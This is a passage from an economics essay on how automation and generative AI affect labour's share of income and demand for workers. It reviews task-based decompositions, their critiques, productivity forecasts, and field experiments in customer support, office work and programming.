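The mechanisation of American farming is a useful historical case because there is little doubt about what the machines did. Reapers and threshing machines took over work that people had done with scythes and flails. Between 1850 and 1910, labour's share of value added in farming fell from 33 to 17 percent, so value added had to almost double to keep total farm pay unchanged.

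Over the same years the labour share in industry rose from 47 to 55 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo interpret this as reinstatement, with factories and railways creating work for machinists, engineers, clerks and managers faster than they mechanised older work. The composition effect also favoured labour, because a dollar of value added that moved from farming to industry paid 14 cents more to labour in 1850 and 38 cents more by 1910.

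The case shows that an economy can go through very heavy displacement in its largest sector without a collapse in demand for labour, provided another sector is adding tasks. The figures are rough, though, because families who owned nineteenth-century farms did much of the work on them, and how much of a family's income counts as pay for work is partly a matter of convention.

### Checks against direct measures of technology

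Because the change in task content is a remainder, it could contain anything that the other three terms leave out. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore tested whether it was related to technology they could measure separately. Industries that installed more robots lost more task content between 1987 and 2017, as did industries with more routine jobs. For every additional 10 percentage points in the share of an industry's workers in routine occupations in 1990, its task content fell by about 4 percent more.

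The checks on reinstatement use two measures of new work. The first is the share of new job titles in the occupations an industry employs. Each additional percentage point was associated with a gain in task content of about 1.6 percent. The second is the number of "emerging tasks", which workers report as new to their occupations and the US government records in its occupational database. Industries with more emerging tasks also gained task content.

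All these correlations have the expected sign, and they remain when Acemoglu and Restrepo control for Chinese imports and offshoring. This is good evidence that the remainder partly reflects automation and new tasks. The correlations don't rule out other influences on the remainder, since a measure could rank industries correctly and still overstate the total.

### Testing the assumptions

The method assumes that an industry never automates and adds tasks at the same time, which is plainly false of most industries. If automation lowers an industry's task content by 2 percent a year and new tasks raise it by 1.5 percent, the method records displacement of 0.5 percent and no reinstatement. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore regard their estimates of both effects as lower bounds. But errors can also push the estimates up. Labour shares often rise in a recession, when firms keep more staff than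 their sales justify, and fall back afterwards. Unless the five-year averages smooth this out completely, the method will count the rise as new tasks and the fall as automation. The net change of −0.35 percent a year is more reliable because it does not depend on how one divides it between displacement and reinstatement.

Uncertainty about σ has surprisingly little effect on the estimated change in task content. *Technology, Task and wage-bill changes in the EU countries* (De Nardis and Parente, 2021) lists published estimates of σ from 0.18 to 1.22 for Germany and from 0.07 to 1.54 for Italy. In the manufacturing example, the change in task content is −14 percent if σ is 0.5 and −12 percent if it is 1.25. For prices to explain the whole fall at σ = 0.8, labour would have had to become nearly three-quarters cheaper relative to machines.

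The assumption about workers' productivity matters more. If productivity grows 3 percentage points a year faster in one industry than on average, and σ is 0.8 and the labour share 60 percent, the method wrongly records 0.24 percent of displacement in that industry every year. Where productivity grows more slowly than average, it records reinstatement that never happened. These errors largely cancel in the national total, but they inflate the estimates of both displacement and reinstatement. De Nardis and Parente avoid the problem by using each industry's own productivity growth. But automation itself raises output per worker, so they acknowledge that treating all such growth as an improvement in labour makes their estimate of lost task content a lower bound.

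Market power is a more serious problem for the 2019 method, which counts a fall in the labour share caused by higher profits as displacement. De Nardis and Parente add a separate term for the markup, the ratio of price to cost. They find that rising markups explain a good part of the fall in the labour share in France and Spain since the 1980s, whereas falling markups mostly supported the labour share in Germany and Italy. Even so, task content shifted against labour in all four countries from the 1990s.

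Automation can look like market power in their markup measure. They estimate changes in the markup from sales divided by the cost of wages and materials. Suppose a firm sells goods for $100 and spends $30 on wages and $50 on materials. If a machine cuts wages to $24, the measured markup rises from 1.25 to 1.35, even though the firm has not raised its prices and may be spending all the savings on the machine. So each version of the method is biased toward one of the two explanations.

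Employers' power over pay is even harder to separate out. When employers can pay workers less than they add to output, the labour share falls, as it does when machines displace workers, and the accounts do not show which caused the fall. De Nardis and Parente found no significant link between displacement and trade union membership. This is some reassurance, but union membership is only one source of bargaining power, and their test had 41 observations.

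Offshoring is not separable from automation in principle, because when a firm moves sewing abroad, its own workers lose the task just as if a machine had taken it. Researchers can only try to control for offshoring with data on imported parts and services. In the European comparison, industries that imported more of their inputs had, if anything, less displacement. American studies have found the opposite association between imports and the labour share, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

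### Grossman and Oberfield's criticism

Grossman and Oberfield (2022) give the most thorough criticism of this kind of inference in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, a review of research on why workers' share of income fell. Oberfield also co-authored the estimate of σ that Acemoglu and Restrepo use. Grossman and Oberfield object to measuring technology as a remainder, because even if an economist knows σ and observes a shift in demand from labour to capital, falling trade costs or changing tastes could have caused it as easily as machines. They also describe σ as notoriously difficult to estimate, because firms choose how much labour and capital to use at the same time as the prices of both adjust.

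They also doubt that comparisons between industries can show what happened to the whole economy. Suppose σ is below 1 and a technology makes workers more productive in some industries than in others. At given wages, the labour share falls most where productivity rose most, so a comparison seems to show technology hurting labour. But if capital is easy to expand, wages across the economy rise until the average labour share is back where it began. The comparison does not capture this recovery because wages rise in every industry.

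Grossman and Oberfield apply the argument to a 2018 study by David Autor and Anna Salomons, which attributes a fall of about 7 percentage points in the labour share of 19 countries to productivity growth. Autor and Salomons estimated a coefficient of −0.58 between productivity growth and the labour share, which is close to the −0.54 predicted by a model in which technology has no long-run effect on the labour share.

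This objection applies only partly to the 2019 decomposition, which uses the wages each industry actually paid and so includes economy-wide wage growth. It applies more strongly to the checks against measures of robots and routine jobs.

An industry's labour share can also change without any firm changing how it works. Suppose an industry has two firms of equal size, with labour shares of 70 and 50 percent. If customers move until the second firm has three-quarters of the industry's value added, the industry's labour share falls from 60 to 55 percent, and the decomposition counts the fall as displacement. Grossman and Oberfield cite evidence that this matters in American manufacturing, where the labour share of the median plant rose between 1967 and 2012 while that of the sector fell. However, plants with low labour shares also reduced them further as they grew, and larger plants tend to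 use more automation. Some of the fall that seems to come from customers switching firms may therefore come from automation.

Economists disagree even about how much the labour share has fallen. American statisticians used to treat software as a running cost but now count it as an investment, which adds it to value added. If a firm pays $60 in wages and has $40 left after buying $10 of software, its labour share is 60 percent under the old rule and 55 percent under the new one. As spending on software grew, the new rule lowered the measured labour share. Under the old rule, the labour share is still rather low but well within its range over the past century. Another study that Grossman and Oberfield review traces about a third of the apparent decline to the way the official series divides the income of the self-employed between labour and capital. Because a decomposition uses the measured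 labour share, it can count the effects of these accounting conventions as displacement.

Grossman and Oberfield conclude that the published explanations add up to several times the actual decline in the labour share. They suspect that researchers often count the same cause under different names. For example, a technology that only large firms can afford may appear in one paper as automation and in another as market power. ITIF (2019), an American think tank, disputes that automation is reducing workers' share of income and worries that the claim will lead to taxes or bans on robots. It argues that automation raises living standards, but that point concerns value added and is compatible with a falling labour share.

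Acemoglu and Restrepo answer the point about remainders most directly in their later work on wage inequality. In the *Supplement to “Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality”* (2022), they define displacement in two ways. One uses the whole decline in an industry's labour share, and the other uses only the part they attribute to automation. Offshoring, market power and accounting changes can affect the second measure only to the extent that they are correlated with automation.

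In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu and colleagues also compare automation and new tasks with markups, shifts between industries and productivity trends within industries. These other factors had a much smaller effect on differences in wage growth between groups. Both replies are persuasive about which groups lost relative to others, but because they cover only relative wages, they are weaker on Grossman and Oberfield's question of how much of the fall in the national labour share automation caused.

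### Other countries

Two studies have applied the method to Europe, where the balance between the effects was more favourable to labour than in the United States. Lábaj and Vitáloš (2020), in *Automation and labor demand in European countries*, compared ten countries with the United States from 1997 to 2016. The table gives their totals for the whole period as a percentage of the wage bill.

| | Displacement | Reinstatement | Net change in task content |
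|---|---|---|---|
| Ten European countries | −10.1 | +9.9 | −0.3 |
| United Kingdom | −9.1 | +17.1 | +6.2 |
| France | −6.2 | +8.5 | +2.7 |
| Germany | −14.5 | +10.4 | −4.7 |
| Sweden | −18.6 | +10.5 | −7.6 |
| United States | −12.8 | +6.7 | −6.6 |

The American row is equivalent to displacement of about −0.67 percent a year and reinstatement of about +0.35 percent, almost the same as the 2019 estimates, although it comes from a different database and a shorter period. The first two columns do not add up exactly to the third because the third does not use five-year averages. The United States differed from Europe mainly in its weak reinstatement. Finland had slightly more displacement than the United States but more than twice as much reinstatement, and Lábaj and Vitáloš could not explain the difference.

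Displacement was larger in the countries where robots per worker grew most, such as Germany and the Czech Republic, and smaller in France and the United Kingdom. Reinstatement had no relation to robots. The framework predicts this pattern, but the comparison covers eleven countries and has no controls.

Individual countries' results are much less reliable than the average. If the British calculation starts in 2000 instead of 1997, the net change in task content goes from +6.2 to −0.5 percent. De Nardis and Parente used the same European database and found that task content in France worsened enough to be the main reason its labour share fell, whereas Lábaj and Vitáloš found a gain. The two studies differ in their years, their industries and their treatment of productivity and markups. Because such choices can change the sign of the result, it is weak evidence about any single country.

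The study of four countries found that displacement in the United States occurred mostly in manufacturing, while in Europe less technical services also contributed a good deal. Across European industries, De Nardis and Parente found no significant link between displacement and robots, though robot statistics largely leave out services. They did find a link with software. An industry whose software investment grew 10 percent more had about 1.5 percent more displacement. This is a correlation across a few dozen industries, but it suggests that the method can detect automation outside factories.

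### Why industry accounts are slow to show generative AI

None of these decompositions could isolate generative AI, because they end in 2016 or 2017, and ChatGPT, which brought the technology to a wide public, came out in November 2022. Both European studies use the EU KLEMS database, and the releases listed in the University of Groningen's *EU KLEMS* run to 2020 at the latest.

The five-year averages add a further delay. De Nardis and Parente point out that the last two years of any series have no estimate, because each average needs two years of data on either side. The first five-year window that falls entirely after the release of ChatGPT runs from 2023 to 2027 and yields an estimate for 2025, which nobody can calculate before 2028. Shorter windows would give earlier estimates, but the business cycle would affect them more, and the pandemic disturbed labour shares just before the period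 of interest.

More data would not settle the matter, because the method measures all changes in task content together and does not isolate those caused by AI. Some economists use models instead. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) splits the response of wages to a 10 percent expansion of AI into a productivity effect and a displacement effect. It calculates both from chosen values, including an elasticity of substitution of 2, rather than from industry records. The split helps show how the effects depend on those values, but it does not measure what AI has done.

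The way firms pay for generative AI also makes its effects harder to measure. A firm that buys a robot owns capital, and the robot's earnings stay in the firm's value added. A subscription to an AI service counts as a purchase from another company, like electricity or legal advice. Suppose a firm sells $200 of services, spends $100 on supplies and pays $60 in wages, so its labour share is 60 percent. If a machine it owns replaces $6 of wages, the labour share falls to 54 percent. If a $4 subscription replaces the same work, value added falls to $96 and the labour share falls only to about 56 percent. The rest of the change appears in the industry that sells the subscription, where it may look like a shift in the mix of industries. The firm's accounts would be identical if it had paid the $4 to a call centre abroad.

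## Applying the framework to generative AI

Industry accounts will not show the effects of generative AI for some years, so economists have also estimated them from particular uses of AI. They decide how each use changes production, then add up the results.

### Four channels

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) lists four channels through which AI can raise productivity. The table gives an example of each and the effects on labour demand that follow from the framework.

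| Channel | Use of AI | Effects on labour demand |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | An agent matches invoices to orders and pays them, which a clerk used to do | Displacement and productivity effects |
| Task complementarity | A chatbot searches the repair manuals for a technician, who finds the fault sooner | Productivity and substitution effects |
| Deepening of automation | A better chatbot replaces a clumsy one that already answered customers' questions | Productivity effect |
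| New tasks | A nurse reviews a care plan that an AI system has proposed | Productivity and reinstatement effects |

Acemoglu calls augmentation "task complementarity" because some writers use "augmentation" for new tasks. AI may complement workers by giving them better information, or by taking over part of a task and letting them specialise in the rest.

Acemoglu leaves the deepening of automation out of his forecast because, he reasons, generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and older software had already automated. That was reasonable in 2024, but generative AI has since automated tasks itself, and each better model that replaces an earlier one deepens automation in those tasks.

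Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* gives the example of a nurse who takes on the new task of checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, describe similar new tasks in office work. They report that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything the agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half their week, so employees turned to "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing. As an AI developer, Anthropic adopts AI earlier than almost anyone, so its experience shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they will be elsewhere.

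Acemoglu also counts the reorganisation of production as part of the new-task channel, and it may be an important part. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use its AI model, Claude, and heard that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces.

### The drafting tool

Many uses of AI do not fit neatly into one channel. Suppose an analyst spends ten hours on a market report: three on research, four on the first draft and three on revising it. Her firm buys a tool that writes the draft in a minute. She needs an extra hour to check it for errors, so a report now takes her seven hours.

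If the task is "writing the first draft", the tool has automated it. Four hours of work have moved from labour to capital, and checking the draft is a new task that returns one hour to labour. If the task is "producing the report", a person still performs it, and the tool has augmented her because she finishes 43 percent more reports per hour.

| | The task is "writing the first draft" | The task is "producing the report" |
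|---|---|---|
| Work that moves to the machine | 4 hours per report | None |
| The hour of checking | A new task | Part of the same task |
| Channel | Automation, plus a new task | Task complementarity |
| Analyst's time per report | 7 hours | 7 hours |

A tool automates a task when it does all of it, and augments a task when it does only part of it. Almost every tool automates something if tasks are defined narrowly enough, since even a spelling checker takes over looking up words, but hardly any tool automates a task as broad as "running the firm".

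Whether the change is called automation or augmentation, a hundred reports take 700 hours instead of 1,000, and the firm has to sell 143 to keep its analysts as busy as before. But the label matters to an economist who infers a lower labour share from "automation" or an unchanged one from "augmentation".

Suppose the analyst costs $50 an hour and the tool costs $20 per report. A report used to cost $500, all of it wages, and now costs $370, of which $350 is wages, so labour's share of the cost has fallen from 100 to 95 percent. If the report is treated as one task that people perform, labour's share in the model is 100 percent. If it is treated as a series of steps with σ = 1 between them, the share is 60 percent, because the firm would keep spending 40 percent of its budget on drafting however cheap drafts became. No firm would do that, since an extra draft of the same report is almost worthless.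 Between the steps of one report σ is close to zero, and with that value the model with separate steps also gives about 95 percent. Either way of defining tasks can therefore work, but σ has to match the definition, and an estimate of σ between broad occupations is no guide to its value between the steps within one piece of work.

Acemoglu describes the same ambiguity in programming. A coding assistant writes some of the routine code, while people still plan, debug and check the program. Whether this raises or lowers demand for programmers depends on the sizes of the displacement and productivity effects, on σ, and on how strongly customers respond to cheaper software.

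Agents change the answer because they do longer stretches of work. If the analyst's firm can give an agent the goal "report on this market" and get back a finished document, the agent automates "producing the report" as well as "writing the first draft". AI then augments only tasks as broad as "advising the client".

### Exposure scores

To apply the framework to a whole economy, economists need to classify thousands of tasks. They usually start with an exposure score, an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could speed up or perform. The score does not measure whether anyone uses AI for that work.

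The best-known scores come from Eloundou and colleagues (2024). They had the language model GPT-4 judge which of 19,265 tasks and 2,087 broader work activities AI could affect, based on descriptions from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. People also rated the activities as a check. One version of the score covers what language models could do directly at the time, and another adds software that developers might build on top of them.

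By these scores, 80 percent of American workers have jobs in which language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks. Acemoglu used the scores to estimate how much work AI could affect heavily, rather than how many workers it could affect. He counted a task only if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it, weighted occupations by their total pay, and arrived at 20 percent of all work.

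Neither number distinguishes automation from augmentation, as Eloundou and colleagues point out. The analyst's report would get a high score whether AI drafts it for her or an agent replaces her. In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic weighted exposure by how often Claude succeeds at each task. Data entry keyers were still highly exposed, but this adjustment doesn't show which channel applies either.

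Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, object that exposure scores treat AI as taking tasks one at a time while a person coordinates the rest. Coordination is part of what protects a paralegal, for example, but an agent that finds the cases, drafts the memo and checks the citations also does the coordinating. The objection is a good one, but their own score does not capture it. They multiply AI's capability at each task by a "workflow coverage" factor that cannot exceed 1, so the factor can never raise the result. They also set the factor by keywords, so a task that contains the word "negotiate" loses a quarter of its coverage, while "Consult with clients after sales or contract signings to resolve problems" loses nothing. Their projection that 93 percent of 236 occupations will reach at least moderate risk in the San Francisco area by 2030 is therefore weak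 evidence.

### What chat logs show

AI companies can see what people ask for. The Economic Index sorts conversations into five types, and counts two as automation and three as augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task ("translate this document") or hands it over and then asks for changes ("make it more casual"). In augmentation, the user works through a task with Claude, has Claude check their work, or uses Claude to learn.

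On Claude.ai, the public version, 44 percent of conversations in February 2026 were automation and 53 percent were augmentation, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a set of notes on the March edition. The balance has moved little since January 2025, when augmentation was 57 percent, and automation was ahead only in the August 2025 sample.

Firms that connect Claude to their own software through its programming interface (API) delegate more. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77 percent of business API uses as automation. That figure is probably out of date, because Anthropic (2026) reports in the March 2026 edition that automation on the API later fell sharply.

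These percentages count conversations, so a two-line translation counts as much as a long session that produces a report. Many conversations are also unrelated to paid work. In February 2026, 42 percent of those on Claude.ai were personal and another 12 percent were coursework.

The task-boundary problem also returns here, because users decide where a conversation starts and stops. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) illustrates augmentation with the request "let's write this report together". If our analyst revises her draft in the chat, the conversation may count as augmentation, but if she asks for the draft and revises it in her word processor, it counts as automation, although she may spend the same seven hours. Software also sets task boundaries, as when Claude Code, a programming agent, breaks a job into many small API requests and the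 Index labels each one as a separate task.

People increasingly use Claude for long agentic work. In the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) rated Claude's autonomy, or how much it decides by itself, on a five-point scale. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work, for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. About two-thirds of the overall gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and one-third from their using Claude Code for different outputs. The automation share on the public site will therefore understate delegation as work moves to agents.

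### What workers report

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, instead surveyed a representative sample of American workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They identified each person's occupation and listed its ten most important tasks from O\*NET. Respondents marked the tasks they regularly perform, and then those for which they use generative AI. The adoption rate for each task is the percentage of workers performing it who use generative AI for it.

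Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers use it. People doing similar work in the same job often differ in whether they use it.

Exposure scores explain between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in AI adoption between occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers use AI less than their exposure suggests, perhaps because of data privacy rules or modest technical skills. Workers with a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs use it more. An employer's rules can matter as much as the technology.

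The survey also reveals a flaw in how chat logs are classified. O\*NET describes tasks by their purpose in a job, but the software that classifies conversations usually doesn't know the user's occupation. More than 15 percent of chats with OpenAI's ChatGPT fall under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 percent of workers have an occupation for which O\*NET lists that task. Most people in other occupations who edit with AI are preparing reports or legal documents. Bick and colleagues compared their figures with logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and no two of the four measures had a correlation above 0.4.

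A survey of this design misses tasks that a firm has given entirely to an agent, because the firm's workers no longer perform those tasks and will not mark them. The survey is therefore better at finding AI that helps workers than AI that has replaced them, while API logs have the opposite bias.

### Acemoglu's forecast

Acemoglu combined exposure scores with other evidence to forecast how much AI would add to productivity in ten years. He relied on Hulten's theorem, a result about competitive economies:

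Productivity gain = share of GDP spent on the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks.

If a task takes up 2 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.2 percent more with the same labour and capital. Firms will also rearrange their other work, but in a competitive economy small rearrangements add almost nothing, because firms were already using their resources about as well as they could.

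In a draft of April 2024, Acemoglu took 19.9 percent of tasks as exposed, assumed that firms could profitably use AI in 23 percent of these within ten years, and put the cost saving at 15.4 percent:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.154 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percent over ten years.

The published version has a cost saving of 14.4 percent and a gain of 0.66 percent, or about 0.06 percent a year. In two experiments, AI made writers and customer service staff 27 percent faster on average. Multiplying that figure by labour's share of costs in the affected industries, 53.5 percent, gives the saving.

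Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered work that AI can learn easily. Boiling an egg is easy to learn because the result is obvious and depends on a few simple actions. Many real decisions are harder because they depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success. He assumed that at most 73 percent of exposed tasks are easy and that AI saves a quarter as much on the others, which lowers the gain by a fifth, to 0.53 percent.

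Investment raises GDP beyond the gain from productivity. With the 0.66 percent productivity gain, Acemoglu expected GDP to be 0.9 to 1.2 percent higher after ten years, or up to about 1.6 percent higher if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation. In 2023, Goldman Sachs had forecast a 7 percent rise in world GDP.

### Inputs that have aged

The forecast was a reasonable use of the evidence in early 2024, but several of its inputs are based on older technology. The writers in the experiment used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. The task exposure ratings came from GPT-4, before agents could complete long tasks on their own.

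The 23 percent figure is the weakest input in Acemoglu's estimate. It comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, and Acemoglu applied it to language tasks because he had no other source. Firms often have to pay for a computer vision system suited to their own task, whereas an office that subscribes to a general assistant can use it for hundreds of tasks at no further cost. Models of a given quality have also become much cheaper since 2024. But when Acemoglu assumed a faster fall in chip prices, his estimate rose only to about 0.9 percent.

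Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, apply essentially the same formula to newer data. They distinguish a task, such as reviewing contracts, from an instance of it, such as one contract. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of tasks, weighted by pay, and that people or firms used it in about 10 percent of the instances of those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. With their assumed savings, the formula gives a productivity gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent, so the economy may already have had about half of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years. The 10 percent is a judgement based on a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, adjusted because those firms use it for only some of their work.

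The paper then sets out three scenarios for 2030. The table compares them with the published version of Acemoglu's forecast.

| | Acemoglu, over ten years | Modest, by 2030 | Substantial, by 2030 | Extreme, by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4.6% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Saving in labour cost on that work | 27% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Productivity gain from the formula | 0.7% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14% |
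| Gain in GDP | 0.9–1.2% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast but arrives several years sooner. The larger scenarios differ from it mainly in how much work people do with AI, and less in how much each use saves. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and their paper comes from Anthropic, which sells the technology. Some economists who commented on a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should make clear how fast AI's capabilities and use are growing.

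Estimates based on chat logs are higher still. According to AllMind's *Anthropic’s usage stats paint a detailed picture of AI success*, Anthropic's January 2026 figures imply productivity growth of about 1 to 1.2 percent a year, down from an earlier 1.8 percent. Even 1 percent is more than fifteen times Acemoglu's annual rate. The time saved on a task, estimated from conversations with Claude, is around 80 percent. Korinek and colleagues consider this too optimistic and start from about a quarter of that gain, measured in logarithms.

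### Objections to the method

Even with better inputs, Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. When tasks are complements, a task that becomes much cheaper also takes a smaller share of spending, so each further saving on it raises productivity by less. In the substantial scenario, the formula gives 3.2 percent and the full model gives 2.9 percent. The error grows with the size of the change, so the 14 percent in the table is only a rough estimate.

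The theorem also assumes competitive markets, so the formula misses the waste that arises when AI replaces workers whose pay includes a rent.

Other omissions make the formula's estimate too low. It adds up savings task by task and ignores that the saving on one task can depend on who performs the next. Suppose an insurance claim passes through five steps of ten minutes each, and each of the four handovers takes another five minutes because the next person has to read the file. Automating one step saves at most ten minutes, so the formula counts at most 50 minutes for all five. An agent that handles the whole claim saves 70 minutes because it also removes the handovers.

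The formula also starts from existing tasks, so it leaves out new ones and most of the gains from reorganising work. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could raise productivity more than the channels he measures, though he warns that some may be harmful. He also leaves out AI's effect on science, which he thinks is unlikely to be large within ten years. Korinek and colleagues include this effect and find it small by 2030, because physical work still limits research and new ideas take years to accumulate. More than one of their reviewers thought they had underestimated it.

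For workers, the formula's most important limitation is that it gives the same productivity gain whether AI automates or augments. Acemoglu could therefore combine the two without harming his forecast, but nobody can predict labour demand that way. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of all work by 2030. Korinek and colleagues assume that three-quarters of this is automation and that one new task appears for every four that machines take over, so people lose a net 6.75 percent of their tasks. If only half were automation, as on Claude.ai, people would lose 4.5 percent, with the same productivity gain.

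A third of the predicted loss thus depends on how one classifies uses like the drafting tool. The assumption about new tasks is at least as uncertain. In the modest scenario, one new task appears for every two that machines take over, a ratio from Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for 1987 to 2017, before generative AI was in wide use.

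## Evidence on single tasks

Acemoglu took the cost saving in his forecast from two experiments, one with writers and one with customer service staff, and researchers have since run many more. In their review, *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) report productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, where people do their normal jobs. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple tasks with a clear goal, so these figures are a poor guide to work that is ambiguous or depends on many other people.

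A time saving can be augmentation or partial automation, depending on how one defines the task. It cannot show whether demand for labour has risen or fallen, because a trial inside one firm seldom measures how much more customers buy.

### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. The assistant suggests replies to customers, drawing on transcripts of conversations handled by the firm's best agents. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average.

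Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. In a 2023 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a gain of 34 percent for novices and low-skilled agents, and almost none for the most experienced. Althoff and Reichardt call this pattern simplification. The Congressional Research Service points out that such a tool also turns the best agents' know-how into something their employer owns.

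If customers raise the same number of issues as before, a 15 percent gain means the firm needs 13 percent fewer hours from its agents. People contact support because something has gone wrong, so faster answers are unlikely to bring in many more questions. A productivity effect large enough to offset the lost hours would probably have to come from elsewhere, for example if the firm lowered its prices and sold more of its main product.

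An experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba shows that speeding up one step may shorten the whole task only slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a random half of them an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. These agents identified problems 7.9 percent faster than the others, but their chats were only 1.1 percent shorter. Identifying the problem takes about 36 seconds of a chat that lasts almost eight minutes.

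The effects are small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that an agent who went from never using the suggestions to using them in every chat would identify problems 28 percent faster and finish chats 4 percent faster.

Customers gave slightly higher ratings to agents who had the assistant, but they were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem. The assistant seems to have improved the conversation without solving more problems. Among the fifth of agents with the best prior ratings, ratings fell and more customers came back. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and these top agents spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted routines that already worked well. All the agents were fairly new, so the result may not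 apply to veterans.

Agents who used a suggestion usually sent it unchanged. In those chats, software displaced agents from the small task of drafting the diagnosis, while they handled the rest of the conversation themselves.

### Office software

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader trial, with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Between September 2023 and October 2024, each firm gave a random half of its participants Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into their email, documents and video meetings, for six months. Dillon and colleagues recorded how long people spent in each program but not what they wrote.

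People who received Copilot spent on average 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those who didn't. But many recipients hardly used it, so the researchers also estimated the effect on people who used it in at least half of the weeks because they had received it. These regular users saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31 percent of their email time. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because it counts any time that occasional users saved as if regular users had saved it.

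Regular users also gained about four hours a week of uninterrupted time, and there are signs that they finished documents 5 to 25 percent faster. They spent as much time in meetings as before, even though people used Copilot most often there. There was no clear increase in the number of documents they wrote, and no sign that they took on new responsibilities.

The time saving is evidence of augmentation, or of partial automation where Copilot drafted the email. The trial found no new tasks, which reinstatement would require, but the conditions made them unlikely. A worker can change how she answers email on her own, but shortening meetings or dividing work differently requires colleagues to agree, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with the tool. Participants also used Copilot in 6 percent of weeks at one firm and 75 percent at another, and their firm predicted their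 use better than their industry or earlier habits did. The trial took place in Copilot's first year, before agents could carry out long pieces of office work.

### Programming

Programmers have had the most capable AI tools for the longest time, and the evidence on how these tools affect their work has changed quickly. In a randomised trial in early 2025, the research organisation METR found that experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI.

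METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025. The 57 programmers worked on more than 800 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and the 47 new recruits finished them 4 percent faster. The samples are small enough that neither result rules out a slowdown of up to 9 percent.

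METR thinks the true gain is larger than its trial measured, because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would have taken him twenty. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks where AI saves the most time.

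Asking workers directly doesn't solve the problem. In a May 2026 survey by METR, technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, up from a 30 percent increase a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered from the first trial how badly people can misjudge their own speed.

It is also unclear whether AI narrows the productivity gap between programmers as it does between support agents. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a 2026 study by Daniotti and colleagues, who estimate that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6 percent by the end of 2024. All of the gain went to experienced programmers, although beginners used AI for more of their code (37 percent, compared with 27 percent for experienced programmers). This may be because support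 agents can often tell at a glance whether a suggested reply fits, while judging whether code is correct takes experience.

### From lines of code to released software

Writing code is an early step in making software. Programmers group related changes into a "commit", then open a "pull request" to ask colleagues to check the work and accept it into the shared program. Eventually the team publishes a numbered version, or "release".

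Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the effect of AI at each stage for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised the number of commits by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases by 30 percent.

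The table shows how the gain shrinks from stage to stage. The figures are percentage increases about half a year after adoption.

| | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, from the formula below | Agents alongside the developer, measured |
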